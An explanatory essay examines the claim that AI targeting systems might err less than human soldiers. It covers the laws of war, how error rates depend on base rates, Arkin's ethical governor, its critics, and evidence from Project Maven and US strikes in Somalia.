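# The argument that AI targeting may err less than human soldiers, and its critics

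## What the argument claims and what counts as an error

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions have long existed, such as landmines and the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles. Advances in artificial intelligence have widened the range of things such weapons might attack. For more than a decade, states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Much of that discussion concerns the dangers, but one argument in the weapons' favor is that machines might pick targets with fewer mistakes and fewer crimes than human soldiers, and so spare civilians. This argument has four premises.

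1. Soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes at a substantial rate.
2. Engineers can build machines that err less at the same task.
3. Using those machines would therefore reduce harm to civilians.
4. If so, states should develop them and not ban them.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends all four and argues that machines which outperform soldiers would save civilian lives "even if still imperfect". The United States government made a version of the argument in a 2018 working paper for the CCW, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, and urged states to encourage the technology instead of stigmatising or banning it. Companies that build autonomous weapons and targeting software make similar claims for their products.

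Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that depend on comparing machines with a human baseline, meaning the error rate of people who do the same task under the same conditions. Comparing a machine's score on a test range with a soldier's record in a firefight supports neither premise. Premise 3 requires more than a better score, because it also assumes that armies would attack about as often as before. Premise 4 is a judgement about policy, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it, for instance because nobody would be held accountable for the machine's mistakes.

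The word "ban" in premise 4 also needs qualifying. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a new treaty, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes prohibiting only weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example to places without civilians. No such treaty is close. The CCW's 128 member states met in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules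 on AI weapons*.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

"Machines" in premise 2 can mean two different things. One is an autonomous weapon, which strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits a stored target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC stresses that the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. *Too Early for a Ban* (Evans 2018) quotes a similar Pentagon definition, which expressly includes weapons that a human operator supervises and can override.

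A decision-support system is software that finds or proposes targets for a human, who then decides whether to attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons and describes a risk specific to them, that people will rely too much on the software's output.

The difference changes what premise 2 has to show. For an autonomous weapon, the fair test compares the machine with a soldier. For a decision-support system, it compares a soldier using the software with a soldier working without it, and the result depends heavily on how often the human rejects bad proposals. A soldier who approves everything passes on all of the software's mistakes, while one who checks carefully may do better than either the software or an unaided soldier but takes longer. Good results for one technology are therefore weak evidence for the other. The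 2018 United States paper uses examples of both. It also uses examples of missiles that home in on a target a person has already chosen, which fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

### What the law asks

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC treats the main rules as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

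Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. It is difficult mostly because a person's status can change quickly. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. A soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once. Objects can change status too. A house or a truck becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt about a person or about an object that normally serves civilians.

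Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, so the number of dead does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. An attack that kills civilians, even foreseeably, can therefore be lawful. The ICRC's account of an expert meeting on the rule gives two conditions: the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

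The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use another feasible weapon if it would let a human step in before the strike and so reduce civilian harm. But the same duty could be a reason to use the machine if premise 2 holds and the machine makes fewer mistakes in the conditions at hand.

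All of these obligations fall on people. The ICRC insists on this, and the United States takes the same view. In Evans's summary of the US position, the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, only that people be able to use it lawfully. A machine that mistakes a family's truck for an army truck makes a factual error. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what the people who sent the machine knew and did.

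### Four kinds of error

Consider a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, an example the ICRC uses. While the soldiers ride in it, it is a lawful target. An attack on it can still go wrong in four ways:

- **Missing the aim point.** The missile lands on the house next to the truck.
- **Misidentifying the target.** The missile hits a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.
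- **Acting on outdated or false intelligence.** The missile hits the right truck, but the soldiers got out an hour ago and the owner is driving home.
- **Misjudging proportionality.** The soldiers are on board, but the truck is in a crowded market and the commander accepts too many civilian deaths.

Better guidance corrects only misses. It puts the warhead where someone or something has decided to put it, so if that decision was wrong, a precise weapon still kills the wrong people. The ICRC accordingly distinguishes a weapon's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking it. Evidence about precision bombs is therefore of little use in assessing premise 2 if the dispute is over who gets targeted.

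Most of the argument concerns misidentification. Mistaking a civilian or a civilian object for a target is a false positive. The United States paper acknowledges that soldiers make this mistake in good faith, particularly against armed groups that hide among civilians. Machines can make it too. In the ICRC's example, the movements of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. It also isn't always possible to see whether someone is protected. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, but the two thefts would look the same on camera.

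A perfect classifier doesn't prevent errors caused by bad intelligence. If an informant lies about who lives in a house, a machine that always recognises the house will still send the missile to the wrong family. The law requires attackers to keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Autonomous weapons make this harder because people assess the situation before activating them, and the strike may come much later. But they might also make it easier if their sensors check the target again just before firing and can recognise that something has changed.

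Deliberate crimes fit none of these headings. A soldier who knowingly shoots a prisoner has identified the person correctly and hit the aim point. Premise 1 counts crimes alongside mistakes, so a machine could improve on soldiers by committing no murders of its own, even if it misidentified people just as often. It could also improve on them by misidentifying fewer people, even if deliberate crimes were just as common. A single "error rate" would not distinguish between these two cases.

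### Why proportionality has no answer key

To score a machine on identification, a tester needs to know who was a fighter. That may be very hard to find out in a war, but there is usually a correct answer. Proportionality is different because it partly involves weighing civilian lives against military gain, and competent people weigh them differently.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this by experiment in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries and 234 military officers. Laypeople also took part. The researchers looked at whether experts converged on similar answers, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and resisted bias. Experts and officers, unlike laypeople, did well on responsiveness, but convergence was a problem. *In Bello Proportionality*,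 a later philosophical article on the experiment, interprets it as showing that experts cannot reasonably converge on how many civilians an attack on a lawful target may kill, and concludes that this "casts serious doubt on their ability to provide practical real-life guidance".

States also disagree about the method. Several, including the United States and the United Kingdom, hold that the military advantage should be assessed over an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. A strike that looks excessive on its own could then look acceptable as part of a larger plan.

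Some parts of proportionality can still be tested. Investigators can compare a prediction of how many civilians a bomb will kill with how many it killed. Testers can check whether a machine is inconsistent, for example by accepting more deaths for a smaller gain. They can also test it on cases so lopsided that hardly anyone would dispute the answer. In contested cases, though, a machine's score would measure its agreement with whoever wrote the answers, so a claim that machines judge proportionality "better than humans" has no settled meaning there.

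### How the rate changes with what is counted

Even for misidentification, where right answers exist, the same performance can produce very different error rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that an area contains 100 fighters and 900 civilians, and that a soldier and a machine each observe all 1,000 people. The soldier flags 80 fighters and 90 civilians as targets, and the machine flags 90 fighters and 45 civilians.

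| What is counted | Soldier | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, out of all 1,000 people seen | 110 (11%) | 55 (5.5%) |
| Civilians flagged, out of the 900 civilians seen | 90 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| Fighters missed, out of the 100 fighters seen | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Civilians, out of all people flagged | 90 of 170 (53%) | 45 of 135 (33%) |

The machine does better on every row. Its maker could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy across the 1,000 decisions, and a critic could point out that a third of the people it flags in those same decisions are civilians.

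The gap comes from the base rate, the share of fighters among the people seen. Civilians outnumber fighters nine to one here, so a small percentage of civilians is still a large number beside the fighters. If *p* is the share of fighters among the people seen, *d* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then

civilian share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

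For the machine this gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or one third. If the same 100 fighters were in a city district of 10,000 people, the same machine would still flag 90 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 civilians, or 495, so about 85% of the people it flagged would be civilians. In a trench system where half the people are fighters, only about 5% would be. An error rate measured in one place can therefore be badly misleading in another, even if the machine works equally well in both.

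Counting errors by strike gives different answers again. Suppose the army attacks the 135 people the machine flagged in 90 strikes. Each strike hits one fighter, and half of the strikes also hit one wrongly flagged civilian standing close by. The error rate is zero if only a strike that hits no fighter counts as an error, but 50% if any strike that hits a wrongly flagged civilian counts.

The overall rate in the top row is also misleading, because it adds together missed fighters, who mainly harm the army, and wrongly flagged civilians, who suffer the harm themselves. A machine that flagged nobody would miss all 100 fighters among the 1,000 people and be useless to an army, yet its 10% error rate would beat the soldier's 11%. The relevant figure for premise 3 is the number of civilians wrongly flagged, which in the example is 45 for the machine and 90 for the soldier. A critic who quotes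 the machine's "one in three" should also give the soldier's figure, which is more than half. But the reduction of 45 depends on the machine looking only at the same 1,000 people as the soldier.

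## Arkin's case and how the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for premises 1 and 2. According to *Ronald Arkin*, a profile by the engineering society IEEE, he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology from 1987 to 2022 and is now professor emeritus. With funding from the US Army Research Office, the laboratory studied whether a robot could follow the laws of war better than a soldier. In 2009 it described prototype software that would stop such a robot from firing unlawfully. The prototype had been tested only in simulation.

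Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots could eventually do better than people:

1. A robot doesn't need to protect itself. If it is unsure what it has found, it can hold fire and risk destruction, whereas a soldier who waits may die.
2. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls.
3. It has no anger or fear to cloud its judgement.
4. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly (it is thought) for this reason.
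5. It can combine information from many sensors and intelligence reports faster than a person can.
6. It could watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations, which might make them behave better.

Some of these advantages don't require the machine to choose its targets. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is already out of danger, better sensors also help a human operator, and a camera can record a patrol's conduct without a weapon attached. Being out of danger doesn't prevent every abuse, since Arkin mentions well-documented ones involving Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control. The case for autonomy itself depends mostly on what Arkin says about emotion, stress and speed.

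### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence for premise 1 is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq and was the first in its series to include questions about battlefield ethics. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) also includes theft in the definition. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect.

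Arkin also cites the same survey's findings that about 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. When asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say yes. If those answers reflect what troops do, many crimes are missing from official records.

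These findings only partly support premise 1, because they concern attitudes and misconduct, not how often troops mistook a civilian for a fighter. The 10% is also a share of people, so it can't be compared with a weapon's error rate, which is a share of decisions. Most of the misconduct had little to do with targeting. A drone that picks targets perfectly would not stop a soldier from kicking someone during a house search, unless robots also did the searches.

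Arkin also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Arkin calls the numbers "staggering", but they count witnesses together with those who took part, and many soldiers can witness the same crime.

The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, read the Iraq results more favourably. Wood reports that Pollock said troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited good leadership. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated people or property. The remark applies better to the attitude questions, since many people who deny that noncombatants deserve respect may never harm one. It also suggests better training as another remedy, which the survey team recommended.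 If training works, a future robot would have to outperform better soldiers than those of 2006. Arkin doubts that it works well enough, and thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained".

There is no serious dispute that crimes persist in war. *Taming America's Warriors* (2025), a Marine Corps University Press study of violations by US land forces between 1943 and 2006, calls violence against noncombatants a "persistent feature of war". It is much less certain how common this violence is.

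### The governor step by step

Arkin's proposed remedy is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that break them. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the weapons and the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes the attacks. The check has four steps.

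1. **Gather evidence.** The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every proposed attack.
2. **Check the prohibitions.** These come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may fire. Programmers write each one as a logical formula. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
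3. **Look for an obligation.** The absence of a prohibition isn't enough. At least one order must positively require the attack, or the governor blocks it.
4. **Search for an acceptable way to attack.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which it would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected death and damage. If the damage is still too high, it moves to a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

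A table defines "too high" according to the target's military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. It allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. People set these limits before the mission, so the governor applies their weighing of civilian lives against military gain instead of doing its own. This makes its behaviour predictable but doesn't settle how many deaths are excessive, which even experts disagree on.

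The search has a weakness too. It stops at the first weapon that passes, and because it begins with the most effective one, it may never consider a smaller weapon that would kill fewer civilians. The duty to take precautions arguably calls for comparing all the weapons. The difference could be large with the figures that the prototype used for an attack on a small convoy:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
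|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin and his colleagues made these figures up to test the software, and describe the collateral damage limits as "purely hypothetical" too.

The governor also reports which rule blocked an attack, so that a human commander or the robot's planning software can try something else. Any change to the rules that encode the laws of war requires special "two-key" permission, but an operator can more easily change the rules for a particular mission.

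All four steps rely on the robot knowing what it is looking at. In the design, the perception system gives each object a class *p*, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. Planners set a threshold τ before the mission, and the robot may attack only if

λ ≥ τ

If λ, the robot's estimate of how certain it is that a target is a fighter, is below the threshold τ, the robot can move to get a better view. A higher τ should mean fewer civilians wrongly flagged and more fighters missed. But the estimate can be wrong. If the robot is 95% certain that a farmer is a fighter, the estimate will pass a threshold of 90%, and the governor will then apply its rules to a false assertion. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that it is "a major assumption" of the research that accurate target discrimination is achievable despite the fog of war.

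### Two simulated strikes

The laboratory demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone patrolled two kill zones, looking for enemy soldiers and vehicles. The researchers rated the military necessity of these targets at 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. They also set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

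In one scenario the drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The fighters are inside a kill zone and the drone has identified them correctly, so the control software proposes an attack. The governor then checks a prohibition that applies whenever

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The software classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so both parts are true and the governor blocks the attack without estimating how many mourners might die.

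The formula is stricter than the legal rule it represents. Its description prohibits attacks on cultural property, whereas the formula prohibits attacks on anything close to such property. This errs on the side of restraint, but it shows that a programmer who turns a law into code also changes its meaning, and could just as easily make it looser.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and an obligation states that "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore searches for a place to drop a GBU-12 bomb. It rejects positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects, or the apartment building, because that damage would exceed the collateral damage limit. It finds a position that spares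 both buildings and approves the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

The governor would be working as designed if it caused those deaths, because its table permits limited collateral damage at this level of necessity. The law can also permit foreseeable civilian deaths. It is harder to say whether this attack would be lawful, partly because the governor considers different weapons and positions but not different times to attack. A human crew might wait a few minutes to see whether the taxi drives off, but the governor in this demonstration cannot wait once it has found an acceptable position.

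Both scenarios show that the software can apply rules to facts it already has. They don't support premise 2, because the drone had identified its targets correctly before the governor began, and nobody compared the results with those of human crews given the same information. Arkin himself described the work as "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) and said it was far from ready for use in the field. Even the sympathetic *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls some of the design dated and tells readers to concentrate on Arkin's main point, that humans are "notoriously unreliable systems".

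### Can a robot tell a civilian from a fighter?

Critics challenged the major assumption. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that robots could not distinguish combatants from noncombatants or ensure a proportionate response. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, presents these as two of the most serious ethical problems with autonomous weapons, and Sharkey (2012) argues for prohibition. Human Rights Watch similarly concluded in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards", and called for a pre-emptive ban.

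Arkin replied in 2013 that calling something impossible doesn't make it so, and that people had built supersonic aircraft, submarines and self-driving cars despite such claims. He saw "no fundamental scientific barriers" to robots that outperform humans in moral behaviour. He also accused Human Rights Watch of inconsistency, because it had earlier described the use of precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative. Arkin argued that the same reasoning would favour robots if they turned out to spare civilians, so researchers should find out whether they do before anyone imposed a ban.

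The comparison with aircraft is weak because engineers can tell whether an aircraft has broken the sound barrier. When a robot kills a farmer by mistake, it may record a successful attack on an enemy fighter, and nobody may ever correct the record. Precision weapons are also a poor analogy, since they help hit the chosen target but don't prevent misidentification. Still, Arkin is right that Human Rights Watch was predicting the limits of machines that did not yet exist. "Incapable" is a very strong claim about future technology, and the evidence available in 2012 could only show that robots of the time weren't good enough.

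Others objected to the ban more forcefully. In *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012), the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes asked whether the group preferred such humans to discriminating and proportionate robots. He assumed that the better robots exist, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting "in specific restricted domains" is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged. Sparrow still finds such targeting ethically problematic, but his concession is more useful because it narrows the factual dispute. A robot might be good at recognising a warship on the open sea but hopeless at the very different task of recognising an insurgent in a market.

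### Does removing emotion remove atrocity?

Arkin would expect a robot that can identify people as well as a soldier can to behave better than the soldier, because it feels no rage. The Iraq survey gives this some support. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and losing a team member was also related to more violations.

Human Rights Watch (2012) objects to the same absence of feeling, because autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians. Some of Arkin's own evidence supports this objection. He cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a robot would lack that reluctance as well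 as the rage.

Renic and Schwarz (2023) raise a different objection in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They accept that soldiers driven by rage, fear and hatred have terrorised and murdered innocent people throughout history, but argue that much of the worst killing was dispassionate, with officials sorting people into categories and others killing them as a routine. Their examples include the Nazi camps and British tactics in the Boer War, though they expressly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

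Vietnam is the example closest to Arkin's argument. American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which pressured units to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Troops often identified enemies crudely, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing could count as one. Arkin lists this pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. A robot wouldn't feel the pressure, but its designers and commanders would, and they would write the target profile. If they listed black clothing as the mark of a fighter, the robot would apply that rule to everyone, even though it felt no anger.

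Renic and Schwarz explain cold killing by drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people lose their inhibitions against violence. Authorities approve the killing, routine leaves little occasion for moral questions, and the killers stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three conditions. Operators would defer to a machine they didn't fully understand, often with only seconds to object, and would see the targets as data. They see an early form of this in the US drone programme, and quote Barack Obama's admission that its machinery "started becoming too easy".

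Arkin had already conceded part of this, warning in the earlier article that killing at a distance lets people pretend they are not killing human beings. Arkin concluded that the technology itself needs restraints, which the governor is meant to supply. It could stop some cold killing, because a local commander who wanted a higher body count could not change a prohibition without both keys. But it would not stop the people who hold the keys, or a government that wrote bad rules.

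The two sides are largely talking about different crimes. Arkin is concerned with soldiers who break good rules, while Renic and Schwarz are concerned with organisations that carry out bad ones. The historical cases Renic and Schwarz cite show that people can commit atrocities without anger. But people did the killing in every case, so the cases don't show that autonomous weapons would make atrocities more common, nor do they indicate how many crimes committed in anger the weapons might prevent.

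The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has also defended the weapons by arguing that they don't decide anything and only execute rules that humans have programmed. Renic and Schwarz answer that this is true but incomplete, because modern AI systems also learn from data. In Arkin's design, programmers could still write the governor's prohibitions by hand, but the assertions would probably come from a trained classifier, whose rules aren't written out for anyone to read. Schwarz and Renic continued the argument in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), their contribution to a symposium on Heller's work.

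### Arkin's own limits

Summaries often make Arkin sound more confident than he does in his own articles. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a British group that wants some autonomous weapons prohibited, opens with the military analyst Paul Scharre's account of Arkin's argument that engineers could program such weapons "to never break the laws of war". In his articles, Arkin repeatedly writes that no such machine would be perfectly ethical. He claims that it could do better than soldiers, but "not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he names include identifying targets on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender.

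Arkin also wanted to confine the weapons to narrow, well-defined situations, where they would work alongside human soldiers. Arkin had war between states in mind, and the 2013 article says that robots of this kind are not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency. But the survey used as evidence of soldiers' misconduct comes from a counterinsurgency, where fighters hid among civilians and troops grew angry and frustrated. Robots may therefore have the least to improve in the settings where they are most likely to work. In a tank battle between two armies, for example, a robot would find its targets more easily, but there would probably also be fewer civilians for soldiers to mistreat.

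Arkin's policy position in 2013 was milder than premise 4. Arkin considered an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable, and recalled that a pope had banned the crossbow in 1139. But Arkin did not oppose removing autonomous weapons from the battlefield if international society wanted that, and supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, had called for that April. Under the moratorium, states would not consider deploying the weapons until the technology met international standards. Developers would have to prove that it did, and a simulation in which the enemy is already identified for the drone cannot prove this.

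## The 2018 United States paper, later advocates and the evidence on accuracy

Arkin was arguing about a machine nobody had built, whereas the United States based its 2018 working paper for the CCW mostly on weapons and software that already existed or were under development. The paper listed five ways such technology could protect civilians.

| How it could protect civilians | Example | Who chooses the target |
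|---|---|---|
| Weapons disarm or destroy themselves | Anti-aircraft shells that break up in the air after a miss, so they do less damage when they fall | The gun crew |
| Commanders know more about where civilians are | Software that searches hours of drone video for objects of interest | The commander |
| Planners predict the effects of a strike better | Software that estimates collateral damage in minutes instead of hours or days | The planners |
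| Weapons identify, track and attack targets automatically | The laser-guided bombs that destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam | The planners |
| Troops have less need to fire at once in self-defence | Radar that tracks mortar shells back to the mortar that fired them | Whoever orders the return fire |

People choose the target in every row. The Thanh Hoa bridge is the most striking example, because hundreds of American sorties over seven years failed to destroy it before a handful of guided bombs succeeded. Using fewer bombs probably meant that fewer went astray, but nobody had trouble recognising the bridge. The counter-mortar radar helps locate an enemy, which is closer to the problem of identification, but it can't show whether civilians are sheltering next to the mortar.

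A few other examples are closer to autonomous weapons. The CBU-105 bomb releases submunitions whose sensors find tanks and armoured vehicles. The United States compared it with bombs that scatter unguided submunitions, so the example shows at most that a weapon with sensors can be safer than one without them. The Phalanx gun shoots down incoming rockets and shells, which gives troops time to consider their response, but detecting a rocket in flight has little in common with identifying a fighter in a crowd.

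The paper contains no error rates for soldiers or machines at identifying targets, so it can't support premise 2. Its wording is mostly cautious, saying that technologies "could" reduce the risk to civilians, but its conclusion against a ban is bolder. Most of its examples give no reason to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, because such a ban would not affect laser-guided bombs, mortar radar or collateral damage software.

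Løvold reported that the United States was still resisting binding rules when the CCW met in November 2026. That fits the paper's conclusion, although a government can oppose a treaty for purely military reasons without believing that the weapons would spare civilians.

### The land mine and the school bus

Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, also compares smart weapons with dumb ones. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, Luckey said after a TED talk in April 2025 that there was "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armour. Anduril sells autonomous weapons and would profit if states accepted this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

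The argument is strong here because the machine only has to improve on an ordinary mine, not outperform a soldier. An ordinary mine explodes under a bus or a tank, since nobody is watching when a vehicle drives over it. A sensor could be added that can prevent an explosion but never cause one. Even if it recognised only half the buses, it would save the children in those buses, and the only military loss would be that the mine spared any enemy tanks the sensor mistook for buses.

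The argument works only where the army would otherwise have laid ordinary mines. A drone that searches a town for fighters replaces a pilot or a patrol, who can look before they shoot, and it could err less than a mine and still err more than they would. States could also stop using the mines.

The example is also a weak argument against the treaty the ICRC wants. A mine that attacked only armoured vehicles wouldn't target people directly, and the ICRC might accept it, with restrictions, if its users could understand and predict what it would do. Luckey's argument is a good one against the view that adding a sensor to a weapon always makes it worse, but it doesn't settle whether software should decide which people to attack.

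### People and machines at the same task

The best-known direct comparison comes from Project Maven, the video-analysis effort that the United States cited in 2018. The Pentagon programme applies AI to surveillance images and other data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

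On that task, premise 2 was false. The task was narrow, though, because a tank is much easier to recognise than an insurgent, who may look exactly like a farmer. The figures also measure only how often the soldiers and the software recognised a tank, so software that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%. They leave out the errors that matter most to civilians, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank.

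Earlier versions of Maven did worse. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in the book *Project Maven* that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats those figures but gives no human score for the same terrain. Soldiers also see less well in unfamiliar terrain and bad weather, so a fair test would compare them with the models under the same conditions.

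All of these results come from old software. Image recognition has since improved, and a current system might well beat the 84%. But the drop in accuracy in snow and new terrain matters for any system that learns from examples, because wars tend to involve places and disguises that are missing from the training data. To support premise 2 today, a developer would need to test current software and trained soldiers on the same unfamiliar scenes, with civilians among them, and report both kinds of mistake.

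Human targeting leaves much room for improvement. In 2018, a US task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man, according to an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center (2023). The task force never knew how many people it had killed. Just Security describes two later strikes on civilian cars, one by American forces in Kabul and one by Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. The missile in Lebanon killed a grandmother and three granddaughters. In both cases, people had loaded the cars with what turned out to be jugs of water.

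It's unclear whether software would have prevented these deaths. In Somalia, a program that only counted people correctly might have raised a doubt. The jugs would have been harder to judge, because a camera can show someone loading containers into a car, but water and explosives may look identical from above. A machine trained to treat loading as suspicious would make the same mistake as the crew. It's also unclear how the car in Lebanon was chosen, where there were already reports that Israel was using AI to find targets.

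Some analysts who study such mistakes want to use AI to help people avoid them, which doesn't depend on a machine that can choose targets better than a person can. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which the analyst Larry Lewis co-wrote, the American research organisation CNA matched risk factors seen in real operations with existing AI techniques. It found many possible uses at every stage, from planning an operation to responding after civilians are hurt.

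### Project Maven in Somalia

We could in principle learn more from a real war than from a test. Shabibi (2026) examined the war in Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article written with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. The United States has fought the armed group al-Shabaab there for many years, largely with drones and special forces. Maven's software arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the Airwars version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (2026). Engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so at least the terrain should have resembled the training data.

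Bot Mutiny summarises the Airwars figures for the two years on either side of that date. The death figures are minimum counts, and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
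| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Increase in deaths per strike | | 32% |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher rate, which rose because a larger share of strikes harmed someone. The harmful strikes did not become deadlier, killing between two and three civilians each in both periods.

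That change could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to attribute to chance.

The strikes also took place under different rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement that the military be nearly certain a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without new software. The Intercept (2025) links the tripling of attacks in Somalia to the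 relaxed rules, and notes that casualty counts also rose in other American wars.

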